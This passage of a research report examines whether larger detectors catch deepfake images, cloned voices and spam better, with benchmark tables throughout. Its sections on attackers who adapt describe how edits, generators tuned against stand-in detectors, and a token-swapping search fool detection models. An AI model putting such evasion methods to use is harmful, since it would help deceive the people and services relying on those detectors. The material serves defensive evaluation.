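Yermakov and colleagues got good results from far less data. They trained a detector called BlenD on 25,000 real faces and an equal number of "self-blended" images, without any ready-made deepfakes. A program makes a self-blended image by slightly altering a copy of a real face and blending it back into the original, which leaves a seam but no trace of a generator.

BlenD reached an average AUC of 0.913 on 15 deepfake datasets released between 2019 and 2025, the best of the eight detectors compared. When the researchers varied the size of the training set, the gains levelled off at about 5,000 real images. BlenD's AUC isn't directly comparable with ScaleDF's 0.886, because the test sets differ and BlenD averages its predictions over 32 frames per video. The researchers used ready-made deepfakes to choose the final version of BlenD, but not to train it.

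BlenD uses a version of Perception Encoder with 316 million parameters, about the size at which ScaleDF's gains stopped. Training adjusted only 106,000 of those parameters, so BlenD relied heavily on Perception Encoder's earlier training. Its small training set therefore doesn't mean that a small model would be enough.

Other detectors seem to have learned to find seams without anyone intending it. Yermakov and colleagues trained a detector on FaceForensics++, then retrained it with self-blended images added to the training set. The average AUC rose from 0.893 to 0.911 when the added images were labelled as fake, but fell to 0.828 when they were labelled as real. Labelling them as real taught the detector that a seam does not indicate a fake, so the large drop suggests that seams had been one of its main clues. It must have had others too, since 0.828 is still far better than guessing. CLIP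 and DINOv3 detectors showed the same pattern.

In another experiment, the researchers brightened the face in genuine videos by 10% and left a sharp edge around it. GenD, a leading detector, separated the edited videos from the originals with an AUC above 0.96, although the edits involved no AI. With a blurred edge, a similar result required a 60% change in brightness. A detector like this could wrongly flag a genuine photograph that someone has retouched.

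The shortcut also fails on fakes made without pasting. The table shows AUCs for two parts of RedFace, a 2025 collection of fake faces, and the average across all 15 datasets.

| Detector | Average, 15 datasets | RedFace: face swaps | RedFace: wholly generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenD | 0.913 | 0.870 | 0.715 |
| GenD | 0.904 | 0.996 | 0.239 |
| FS-VFM | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.676 |
| ForAda | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.304 |
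| Effort | 0.869 | 0.908 | 0.297 |

GenD was almost perfect on face swaps but much worse than guessing on wholly generated faces, which it usually rated as more genuine than real ones. BlenD and this version of GenD use the same vision model, so training, not size, explains the large difference between them on generated faces. FS-VFM depends less on seams than BlenD does, and averaging their scores raised the overall AUC to 0.940. Adding GenD did not improve it further.

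### Does a larger vision model help?

The best evidence that size helps comes from detectors built on DINOv3 models of different sizes. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) left each vision model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top, using fakes from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The AUC on images from other diffusion models rose steadily with the size of the DINOv3 model, and the 7-billion-parameter version averaged close to 0.99. That detector is several times as large as Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has about a billion parameters. A large detector can do very well against unseen generators, although an average AUC doesn't show how many fakes it would miss at a strict threshold.

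*LoRC* (2026) also compares sizes of DINOv3. Its method removes the part of the vision model's output that describes the picture's content, so the rest is more likely to show how the picture was made. The table shows accuracy with and without this step.

| Vision model | Method | Standard test sets | Images "in the wild" | Average, three kinds of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-L (about 300 million parameters) | Without removal | 92.8% | 82.7% | 89.9% |
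| DINOv3-L | With removal | 96.5% | 88.1% | 93.6% |
| DINOv3-7B | Without removal | 96.1% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| DINOv3-7B | With removal | 97.6% | 96.4% | 97.4% |

When the detector used the removal step, increasing the model's size added only 1.1 percentage points on the standard tests. On images in the wild, it added 8.3 points and cut the error rate by more than two-thirds. An intermediate model, DINOv3-H+, already averaged 96.8% with about 840 million parameters. The largest model averaged 0.6 points higher but requires much more computing, so *LoRC* uses DINOv3-H+ by default.

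Larger models were also more accurate in other model families, though these comparisons are less controlled. In *PE-Mamba* (2026), a large version of Perception Encoder reached 95.7% accuracy and a "gigantic" version reached 96.6%, but the gigantic version also received more detailed images. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that its method, which needs no training examples, was faster but less accurate with a smaller CLIP model than with a larger one.

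#### Size against the kind of training

Changing the family of vision model can matter more than changing its size. In *PE-Mamba*, the DINO and CLIP models ranged from 91.7% to 94.8%, a gap more than three times the gain from the larger Perception Encoder. *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?* (2026) reports 91.3% for a CLIP model, 92.7% for a DINO model and 95.7% for the gigantic Perception Encoder. Because the last model is both larger and trained differently, the result can't separate the effects of size and training.

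No single model family is best, either. *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (2026) found that CLIP beat DINOv2 at the same size. In *TAP into the Patch Tokens* (2026), models trained with captions also beat the DINO models, and Perception Encoder did best. But in *From Detection to Localization* (2026), DINOv2 beat CLIP, 95.4% to 86.6%. Most of that gap came from photographs with a small altered region, where CLIP was right only 69.0% of the time. The researchers shrank the images for CLIP but prepared them differently for DINOv2, so the shrinking may have removed fine details.

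*Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) suggests another reason. Training a model to match pictures with captions rewards it for recognizing what the pictures show, which may make it less sensitive to small flaws in texture. This could explain why CLIP is weak on local edits, which leave the rest of the picture genuine.

The winning entry in the 2025 IEEE SP Cup, a detection contest, shows that parameter count alone can be misleading. *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Image Detection with Vision Transformers* (Srinanda, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on nearly 400,000 test images.

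| Detector | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 8 million | 0.751 |
| ResNet50 | 26 million | 0.733 |
| DINOv2 | 85 million | 0.928 |
| AIMv2 | 88 million | 0.941 |
| Effort | 210 million | 0.897 |
| AIMv2, DINOv2 and CLIP together | 418 million | 0.968 |

The largest system won and the two smallest did worst, but size did not consistently predict rank in between. ResNet50 did slightly worse than a network a third of its size, and Effort did worse than two models less than half its size. The winner's advantage came from averaging three models that had learned in different ways, not from one larger network. At the threshold where its two error rates were equal, it still missed 9% of fakes and wrongly flagged 9% of real images, far above a 1% limit.

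### Generators missing from the training data

As with text, a detector can score high on familiar generators but fail on new ones. In *D³*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2024) trained six detectors on images from eight generators and tested them on images from those eight and 12 others. The table shows their accuracy.

| Detector | Known generators | Unseen generators |
|---|---|---|
| D³ | 96.6% | 86.7% |
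| UFD | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| Patchfor | 97.9% | 78.9% |
| LNP | 88.1% | 71.9% |
| CNNDet | 93.3% | 69.9% |
| DIRE | 97.6% | 68.4% |

DIRE uses a diffusion model to reconstruct each image and measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. It was nearly perfect on images from the generators used in its training, but the worst of the six detectors on images from unseen generators. Yang and colleagues think it learned the most obvious traces of the training generators and ignored subtler traces that other generators also leave.

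UFD puts a simple classifier on top of an unchanged CLIP model. Its accuracy depended heavily on which generator supplied the training images, even though the detector stayed the same size. After training on images from ADM alone, a diffusion model, it was 83.2% accurate on unseen generators, compared with 58.9% after training on Midjourney alone.

D³ also uses an unchanged CLIP model, but it processes each image twice, once normally and once cut into pieces and shuffled. Shuffling destroys many of the traces specific to one generator, and a small added network learns from what the two versions have in common. This raised accuracy on unseen generators by 5.3 percentage points over UFD. D³ requires more computing per image but only a few more parameters.

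### Images and videos collected online

Images on social media have often been shrunk, compressed or edited, and the generator that made them may be unknown. Early detectors did badly under these conditions. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) tested seven detectors on deepfakes that people had posted online and concluded that none were ready for real use. Many of the videos were made with methods that researchers hadn't been using, so the detectors hadn't trained on similar fakes.

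Newer and larger detectors still lose accuracy on images from the internet. DeFakerOne correctly labelled 99.7% of images in GenImage and 99.5% in DiffusionForensics, two research collections that had also supplied some of its training data. Its accuracy was 80.1% on SynthWildx, a set of images from the social network X, and 65.7% on BFree-Online, another set from the internet. Two detectors designed to find tampering in documents and photographs both scored 67.8% on BFree-Online, probably because they gave almost every image the same label. DeFakerOne, which has 2 billion parameters, may therefore have done no better on that set than a program that gives every image the same label.

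DeFakerOne did better on Chameleon, a set of realistic AI images, with 84.7% accuracy. *LoRC* reports 92.6% on the same images, averaged over real and fake ones. The two measures differ slightly, but DeFakerOne shows no advantage in this comparison, even though it is more than twice the size of *LoRC*'s default vision model.

DeFakerOne's results look much stronger on a very recent generator, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The GuangJian Team used it to create 71 images, including documents, faces and posters, and the detector caught 68 of them (95.8%). Several older detectors scored below 51%. With so few images, the true detection rate could easily be several points lower. All the images were generated, so the test doesn't measure how often DeFakerOne wrongly flags real pictures.

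Detectors also do worse on newer videos. In tests by Yermakov and colleagues, BlenD had an AUC of 0.992 on UADFV, an early dataset, but only 0.756 on DeepSpeak 2.0, from 2025. The best single detector on DeepSpeak 2.0, FS-VFM, reached 0.804. Results were weakest on videos from programs that animate a whole portrait instead of pasting a face into a frame. On videos from one such program, LivePortrait, BlenD's AUC was 0.550, barely better than guessing.

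### Attackers who adapt

A simple edit might get a fake past a detector without a better generator. The GuangJian Team measured how common edits affect the accuracy of DeFakerOne, which was 91.8% on the unedited test images. The table shows its average accuracy over several strengths of each edit.

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.8% |
| Colour saturation | 81.9% |
| Blur | 79.5% |
| Contrast | 76.3% |
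| JPEG compression | 76.2% |
| Brightness | 70.6% |
| Resizing | 69.2% |
| Added noise | 65.3% |

Any phone or laptop can make these edits. They weren't designed to fool DeFakerOne, so an attacker who could test different edits and keep the most successful one would probably reduce its accuracy further. But the strongest edits also make a picture look worse, which limits how heavily an attacker can edit it. DeFakerOne was still more accurate than the other detectors in the test under every kind of edit.

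As with text, attackers do better if they have access to the detector. For *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) consulted ten people from technology companies, news organizations and human rights work, and concluded that detectors become easier to evade as more people can use them. Restricting a detector to a few experts makes it harder for attackers to study, but it also prevents journalists and ordinary users from using it.

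Leibowicz and colleagues base their argument on incentives and access, not on an experiment, and it applies to detectors of any size. A larger detector might take more attempts to fool, but publishing it would also give attackers a stronger detector to practise against. The researchers found no single best policy, and they recommend matching the level of access to how the detector will be used.

### Are newer generators harder for people to spot?

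People don't necessarily find images from newer and larger generators harder to recognize as fake. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, asked 524 people to tell real faces from generated ones. Each participant was tested on fakes from only one of five generators. They took one test, watched a short training video with practice questions, and then took a second test with new images. The training covered all five generators for some participants and only the one they were tested on for others.

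The table shows average accuracy when participants judged one face at a time, where guessing would give 50%.

| Generator | General training: before | After | Specific training: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
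| GPT-5's image generator (2025) | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

Fakes from StyleGAN, the oldest generator, were the hardest to spot. It has about 30 million parameters, compared with about 8 billion for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Guo and colleagues think people noticed that images from the two newest generators looked too perfect, whereas the flaws in StyleGAN's faces are small and local. StyleGAN3, for instance, often leaves oval or diamond-shaped patterns in the skin that are visible only when the image is enlarged.

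The choice of real photographs may have exaggerated the difference. They all came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the collection StyleGAN's developers used to train their face generators. StyleGAN's fakes therefore resembled the real photographs in framing and style, while the other companies' generators had learned from much broader collections. Everyone assigned to a given generator judged the same small set of images, so a few unusually good or bad fakes could have shifted the results.

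Specific training usually helped more than general training. General training lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 images by about 7 percentage points, perhaps because it drew attention to flaws that this generator rarely produces. When 342 of the participants returned five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly.

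## Does the size of the detector matter for cloned speech?

Larger speech detectors usually make fewer errors than smaller ones of the same design, but the gains shrink beyond about a billion parameters. Using more varied training data has generally reduced errors more than increasing the detector's size. A few examples of an unfamiliar generator's output can also help more than a much larger detector. None of the studies below varied the generator's size, so they test larger detectors on cloned voices in general rather than on the output of small generators.

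### How a speech detector works

Most current detectors start from a large model already trained on speech. XLS-R, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, learned from about 436,000 hours of recordings in 128 languages by predicting hidden parts of each recording from the surrounding sound. Whisper learned to transcribe speech by training on 680,000 hours of audio.

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, turn such a model into a detector by adding two small parts:

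1. The pretrained model converts a recording into a sequence of lists of numbers, one list for each short stretch of sound.
2. A pooling layer averages the lists over the whole recording.
3. A final layer turns the average into a score for how likely the speech is to be genuine.

They then train the whole network on labelled genuine and fake speech, whereas many image detectors leave the pretrained model unchanged.

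Speech researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. If a bank used a detector with an EER of 5% at that threshold, it would wrongly flag 500 of every 10,000 genuine calls. Cutting false positives to 1% would require a stricter threshold, and the detector would then miss at least 5% of the fakes, perhaps many more.

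The EER also uses a separate threshold for each test. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking based on 14 test sets, therefore adds a pooled EER, which uses one threshold for all the recordings.

Pretraining makes a large difference. In *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector without a pretrained model had an average EER of 46.5%, compared with 17.4% for one built on XLS-R.

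### The same model at several sizes

Li, Chen and Wei (2024), in *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?*, trained five sizes of Whisper as detectors in the same way, using fakes from six programs. They tested them on other collections, including In-the-Wild, which has recordings of public figures found online, and SONAR, their own set from nine newer generators. The table shows equal error rates (EERs).

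| Parameters | In-the-Wild | SONAR, average | OpenAI voices in SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 million | 50.2% | 45.3% | 91.7% |
| 74 million | 26.0% | 42.8% | 88.8% |
| 244 million | 17.9% | 35.0% | 81.2% |
| 769 million | 14.3% | 30.0% | 78.2% |
| 1.55 billion | 11.5% | 26.7% | 71.0% |

Every increase in size helped, but even the largest Whisper had an EER above 50% on OpenAI's voices, which means it tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than real speech.

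Wave2Vec2BERT, with roughly 600 million parameters, did much better after the same training. Its EER was 10.1% on average and 21.7% on OpenAI's voices. It was pretrained on 4.5 million hours of speech, but the amount of pretraining can't fully explain the result, because HuBERT averaged 12.1% after pretraining on only 60,000 hours. Whisper's training to recognize words may have made it less sensitive to details of the sound that distinguish fake speech from real speech.

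Two other studies of speech-recognition models also found that size helps. In *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025), larger versions of Whisper were less affected by noise and other damage to the recording. *Comparative Analysis of ASR Methods for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2024) found that detection improved with size in most cases but levelled off among the largest models.

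Ge and colleagues trained detectors with 95 million to 2.2 billion parameters on the same 74,000 hours of speech. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Huang, Mao and Qian, 2025) compared four of these detectors on eight test sets. Increasing XLS-R from about 1 billion to 2 billion parameters lowered the average equal error rate (EER) only from 4.47% to 3.94%. In MMS, a related family, increasing the size from about 300 million to 1 billion parameters raised the average from 6.61% to 7.24%.

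### More voices or more generators?

Huang and colleagues also tested what kind of training data helps. A fake recording has a generator and a source, which is the collection of genuine speech that supplied its voice and text. They varied the two separately, always using XLS-R with 300 million parameters and testing on ten other datasets.

One experiment used training data from one, two, four or eight sources, and four generators each made up to 10,000 fakes from every source. The other used one to 16 generators, with up to 40,000 fakes from each. The researchers also trained on smaller shares of the data to compare variety at the same total size. Training on one-eighth of the data from each of eight sources beat training on all the data from one source. With the total held at 40,000 fakes, using 16 generators, with 2,500 fakes from each, also did best.

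To measure overall performance, they combined the EER with the error rate at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which is 1 minus the accuracy (ACC):

CDE = 2 × EER × (1 − ACC) / (EER + 1 − ACC)

If the EER is 4% and the error at the fixed threshold is 12%, the calibrated detection error (CDE) is 6%. CDE fell as a power law as the number of sources or generators grew, much as errors did in ScaleDF. The fits use only four source counts and five generator counts, too few to show how far the trend would continue.

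Adding sources lowered the EER but could reduce accuracy at the fixed threshold. Adding generators improved that accuracy but had a less consistent effect on the EER. Huang and colleagues suggest that varied sources teach a detector what genuine speech sounds like, while varied generators teach it to recognize signs of forgery.

Yi, Xue and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with the same size of XLS-R in *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets*. A detector trained on 94 hours of speech with 53 generators had an average EER of 13.0% on three outside datasets, compared with 19.7% after training on 1,982 hours with 10 generators. When they varied the amount of training data from a dataset but kept the same generators, results on other datasets were usually best with only 10% or 20% of the data. However, a dataset with eight generators gave worse results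 than one with five, so the number of generators isn't the only factor.

### A better mix against a bigger model

Combining existing datasets adds variety, but the largest ones can dominate training. Huang and colleagues therefore treat each pairing of a source and a generator as a separate group. The chance of drawing a fake from a group with *n* recordings is proportional to

*w* = min(*n*, 2,500)^(1/5)

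This rule draws from a group of 100,000 recordings only 1.9 times as often as from a group of 100. With 12 datasets totalling 6,400 hours, it lowered the average EER from 3.29% to 2.34%. Training on a balanced selection of just 200 hours gave an average EER of 2.77%, which was still better than training on all 6,400 hours without the rule.

They then applied the rule to a new collection of 12,000 hours and compared the results with Ge and colleagues' largest detector.

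| Detector | Training data | Average EER, eight test sets | Fakes caught, nine commercial services |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R 2B (Ge and colleagues) | 74,000 hours | 3.94% | 86.3% |
| XLS-R 300M (Huang and colleagues) | 12,000 hours | 2.14% | 92.8% |
| XLS-R 1B (Huang and colleagues) | 12,000 hours | 1.65% | 96.0% |

The smallest detector, with 300 million parameters, beat a 2-billion-parameter detector trained on six times as much data. But the comparison favors the smaller detector, because its new training mix includes material from the datasets behind five of the eight test sets, and Ge and colleagues' training data doesn't. On the other three test sets, the smaller detector's average EER was 1.14% and the larger one's was 1.57%. That reduces the smaller detector's advantage from 46% fewer errors to 27%.

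Size had mixed effects in the commercial test. The larger of the two new detectors caught 87% of the fakes from Alibaba's Qwen3 service, compared with 56% for the smaller, but the smaller one caught more of ElevenLabs's fakes (92% against 86%). The test contained only fakes, so the detectors that caught more of them may also flag more genuine speech.

*Teffic-Audio* (2026), a technical report by the Amphion Team, compares the effects of size and training more directly. The team changed only one at a time and measured the pooled EER on the 14 Speech DF Arena test sets.

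| Pretrained model | Parameters | Training | Pooled EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | 590 million | Merged datasets | 7.2% |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | 590 million | With balanced sampling | 6.5% |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | 590 million | With more genuine speech as well | 5.4% |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | 590 million | Full method, with varied noise and compression | 1.5% |
| w2v-BERT 2.0, first 12 of 24 layers | 300 million | Full method | 2.3% |
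| w2v-BERT 2.0, first 3 layers | 82 million | Full method | 4.7% |
| XLS-R 300M | 340 million | Full method | 6.1% |
| XLS-R 1B | 963 million | Full method | 4.4% |

Better training cut the largest w2v-BERT detector's errors by about 80%. Size helped too: with the full method, a sevenfold increase in size cut errors by about 70%. But the 82-million-parameter version trained with the full method made fewer errors than the 590-million-parameter version trained on the merged datasets alone. The training data included the official training parts of some of the test sets, so these error rates are probably lower than they would be on entirely new data.

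The ranking of commercial detectors doesn't follow size either. In the July 2026 ranking, Teffic-Audio, with 590 million parameters, came first, a detector with 316 million parameters came second (1.6%), and one with 3 billion came third (2.1%).

### Unfamiliar voices and recordings

*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of real and fake media that circulated in 2024, is much harder for detectors than most research datasets. According to *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), the AUC of open audio detectors was on average 48% lower on the collection than on the datasets used in their original tests. Ge and colleagues measured how much detectors improved after further training on examples from the collection. The table shows EERs, with the later results measured on four-second clips.

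| Detector | Parameters | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.3 million | 55.2% | 17.0% |
| RawNet2 | 18 million | 48.2% | 20.9% |
| W2V-Large | 317 million | 33.4% | 19.6% |
| MMS-300M | 317 million | 32.8% | 17.2% |
| XLS-R 1B | 965 million | 26.8% | 11.9% |
| XLS-R 2B | 2.2 billion | 27.8% | 12.1% |

AASIST, the smallest detector, did better with examples than the largest did without them, although the largest has about 7,000 times as many parameters. The detectors would have learned about typical recording conditions from the examples, as well as about the generators. Size still helped among detectors given examples, but only up to 1 billion parameters. On 50-second clips, the 1-billion-parameter XLS-R had an EER of 8.3%, while the 2-billion-parameter version had an EER of 9.7%.

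More data of other kinds does not fully replace such examples. *Alethia* (2026) reports that general speech models trained on 12,000 hours of data still did poorly on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* and on fakes replayed through a loudspeaker and re-recorded.

When only the generator is unfamiliar, very few examples may be enough to adapt the detector. Li and colleagues trained Wave2Vec2BERT on ten recordings of OpenAI's voices, and its accuracy on those voices rose from 78% to about 97% without harming its results elsewhere. HuBERT's accuracy rose from 57% to about 85%. The method worked less well for Seed-TTS, another advanced generator, and training on its voices hurt performance on other datasets.

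*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls unseen generation methods, including some that don't produce high-quality speech, the hardest problem in the field. A detector can therefore miss speech from a crude generator because the generator is unfamiliar. Newer generators aren't always harder to detect. In *RVCBench* (2026), the AASIST detector's equal error rate was 34% on one version of the Higgs voice generator but only 5% on a later one.

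Detectors built on the same pretrained model can also fail on different generators, a difference that size can't explain. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025) tested two XLS-R detectors with different classifiers added on top. One had an EER of 2.6% on FastSpeech2 and 44.3% on Grad-TTS, while the other had 41.2% on FastSpeech2 and 3.4% on Grad-TTS.

Using a far larger model didn't solve the problem. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) compared XLS-R and Whisper with Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. On fakes from one source, SoulX, XLS-R had an equal error rate of 37%, Whisper 41%, and two detectors based on Qwen2-Audio 42% and 50%. On fakes from two other sources, all of them stayed below 10%, but Qwen2-Audio did worst.

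### Fakes designed to fool detectors

In most of these tests, nobody had adjusted the fakes to escape detection. ASVspoof 5, a 2024 contest with 54 participating teams, included fakes that people had. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe how the organizers and two groups of contributors made them:

1. The first group built speech generators, and the organizers trained stand-in detectors on their output.
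2. The second group cloned other voices, checked how well the clones fooled the stand-ins, and adjusted their generators.
3. The adjusted generators cloned a new set of speakers for the contest. Some of these fakes also went through Malafide, a filter designed to mislead detectors.

The attacks in the final test did not appear in the training data. The organizers also compressed many recordings, as phone networks and websites do. The two standard detectors performed far worse on these fakes, though the teams' entries did much better.

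Dowerah and colleagues found that ASVspoof 5 was hard for detectors trained on an older edition. AASIST's equal error rate (EER) was 0.8% on the 2019 edition and 35.5% on ASVspoof 5. Six open detectors built on wav2vec 2.0 models, which are about 1,000 times as large as AASIST, had EERs between 14% and 22%. A commercial detector with 2.1 billion parameters had an EER of 16.3%, while one with 99 million had an EER of 9.9%.

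By 2026, several detectors had EERs below 1.5% on the same test. *Teffic-Audio* suggests that training on compressed speech accounted for much of the improvement. Its 590-million-parameter detector had an EER of 19.7% even though its training data included ASVspoof 5's official training set. Balanced sampling and more genuine speech lowered this to 13.6%, and adding varied noise and compression lowered it to 1.4%. Several of the compression formats, including MP3 and Opus, were also used in the contest. Size mattered more here than on easier tests, and the 82-million-parameter version still had an EER of 9.9% with the full method.

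These low error rates don't show that a large detector would catch fakes from an attacker who can test them on it first. The contributors tuned their generators against small stand-ins such as AASIST and RawNet2, not the much larger detectors that later did well.

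## When spammers and spam filters both spend more computing, who gains?

In the most careful experiment on the question, the spammer gains when the spammer and the operator of the spam filter both double their computing. The experiment also provides weak evidence that much larger filters might eventually reverse this. Filters in everyday use have two further advantages, since they can learn quickly from new spam and use information about an email beyond its wording.

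### Measuring attack and defence on one scale

Howe and colleagues turned language models into spam filters by replacing the last layer with one that classifies emails as "spam" or "not spam", then training them on 20,000 labelled emails. Most of the results come from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. These models are suitable for comparing sizes because they were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text.

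The strongest of the researchers' three attacks is the token-swapping search, which uses the filter's inner workings to choose words to add to the end of an email. The weakest adds random words. The attack success rate is the share of emails that the filter classified correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. This includes genuine emails that the filter mistakes for spam after the attack, a result a spammer would have little reason to want.

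The researchers count both sides' computing in arithmetic operations. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, and running it on *D* tokens takes about 2*ND*. Pretraining a Pythia model on about 300 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 trillion operations per parameter, and the researchers express many of their computing totals as a fraction of that amount.

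### Larger filters without special training

When nobody attacks, a filter's size has little effect on its accuracy. The largest Pythia filter has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the smallest was at least 98.0% accurate in every run and the largest at least 99.0%. In the Qwen2.5 family, filters with 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters both reached 99.5%.

Size didn't reliably protect a filter from attack either. With the same number of search steps, the strongest attack fooled the 6.7-billion-parameter Pythia spam filter more often than the 124-million-parameter one. Larger Qwen2.5 spam filters were no safer than smaller ones. But the result depends on the task. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the same attack fooled the smallest Pythia almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time.

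More computing helped the attacker much more predictably. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose roughly as a power of the computing spent on each email:

*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) = *C* × *κ*^*a*

Here *ρ* is the attack success rate, *κ* is the computing, and *C* and *a* depend on the filter and the attack. If *a* is 1 and the attack succeeds 2% of the time, doubling the computing raises the rate to 3.9%, and using ten times as much raises it to 17%.

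### Training on attacked emails

The operator can respond with adversarial training, much as developers of AI-text detectors train on disguised text. Each round has three steps:

1. A program attacks emails from the training set until it has 200 new attacked examples.
2. It adds them to a pool with the examples from earlier rounds.
3. The filter trains on 1,000 emails, some from the pool and some unaltered.

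Although the attack gets stronger from round to round, its success rate on several of the tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of training. Further training brought the rate below 5% for filters of every size. Accuracy on unaltered emails usually stayed the same or improved. Larger filters needed fewer rounds to become as robust as smaller ones, but each round took so much more computing that they used more in total.

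Adversarial training takes little compute for a large mail provider. In one test on spam, an attack using a millionth of the pretraining compute on each email succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. By the formulas above, if emails are 500 tokens long, attacking one email took as much compute as filtering 1,800, and the training took as much as filtering 18,000, which is how many spam emails Gmail blocks in about a tenth of a second.

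The training worked less well against attacks that differed from those in the pool. It still protected filters of all sizes against a weaker attack that also added words at the end. When the attacker put the words about nine-tenths of the way through the email, the larger filters kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones lost more of it. When the words came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect filters of any size.

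### What happens when both sides double their computing

Howe and colleagues plotted the computing an attacker needs per email to succeed 2% of the time against the computing spent on adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. The slope was below 1 for every size of filter, which means that when the defender doubled its computing, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own.

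Suppose that the slope is 0.5. The attacker's cost then grows as the square root of the defender's:

| Defender's training compute | Attacker's compute needed for 2% success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 32 |

If both sides double their computing, the attacker has 2 units but needs only 1.4 to keep its success rate at 2%. With *a* equal to 1, as in the earlier example, the extra computing raises that rate to 2.8%. If both sides double ten times, the attacker has 32 times as much computing as it needs to stay at 2%, and its success rate rises to about 40%. The slope of 0.5 is invented for this example, but any slope below 1 gives the attacker a growing advantage.

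The slope describes how fast the computing requirements grow, but the totals can still favour the defender because training the filter protects every mailbox at once. But a spammer can send one successful email to thousands of people, which spreads the computing used to write it across many recipients until the filter learns to recognize the copies.

### Could much larger filters favour the defender?

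The researchers think larger filters might give defenders the advantage in the long run. The curves for larger models are higher and further to the left, which means that for a given amount of defence computing, an attacker has to use more computing against a larger filter. One reason is that every step of the attacker's search runs the filter, and a larger filter takes more computing to run.

For example, suppose an attacker can fool a small filter 2% of the time by using a tenth as much compute on one email as the operator used on adversarial training. If that ratio tripled with every tenfold increase in the filter's size, it would rise from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.9 and then 2.7. After the third increase, the attacker would need more compute for a single email than the operator used on adversarial training to defend all of them.

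This prediction assumes that a trend seen up to about 12 billion parameters continues well beyond that size. The operator would also have to keep enlarging the filter, since the slope for any fixed size is still below 1. A filter ten times as large takes about ten times as much computing to check each email.

The experiment also leaves out much of real spam filtering. The emails come from a collection published in 2006, and the strongest attack needs a copy of the filter, which a spammer is unlikely to have. Most importantly for this report, the attacker edits existing emails instead of generating spam with a language model, so the experiment doesn't test whether a large filter catches what a small generator writes.

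### How Gmail's filter became smaller and better

A spam filter can improve while using less computing, as Gmail's did when a new component called RETVec let Google shrink its spam classifier. Many filters split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so a disguised word such as "acc0unt" can turn into unfamiliar pieces. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *RETVec* that the new method starts from the characters of each word and uses a small network to convert them into 256 numbers. Training makes the numbers for a word and its misspellings similar, so the classifier doesn't have to learn every disguise separately.

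The small network has about 200,000 parameters. Google reports that it raised the classifier's spam detection rate by 38%, cut its false-positive rate by 19.4% and reduced its use of machine-learning chips by 83%. If the 38% is a relative increase, the old classifier can't have caught more than about 72% of spam, because no detection rate can exceed 100%. But Google said in 2019 that Gmail was already keeping more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware out of inboxes. The 38% therefore probably describes the text classifier alone, and Gmail's other checks must have caught most of what it missed.

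Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that the company has also added a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam, which blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user-reported messages each day. The model's size may have contributed to these gains, but so may its specialized training. The two changes are compatible because a provider can run a small classifier on all its mail and use heavier computing only on the messages where it helps most.

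### How much spam does AI write?

By April 2025, AI was writing about half of the spam in a large collection from the security company Barracuda, according to its *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda to make this estimate by running AI-text detectors on malicious and unwanted emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers could use them to measure the detectors' false positives.

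The detectors attributed 51% of the spam from April 2025 to AI, but only 14% of the "business email compromise" attacks. In these attacks, someone typically asks a senior employee, such as a chief financial officer, to transfer money. The share is probably lower because these attacks need precision and target fewer people.

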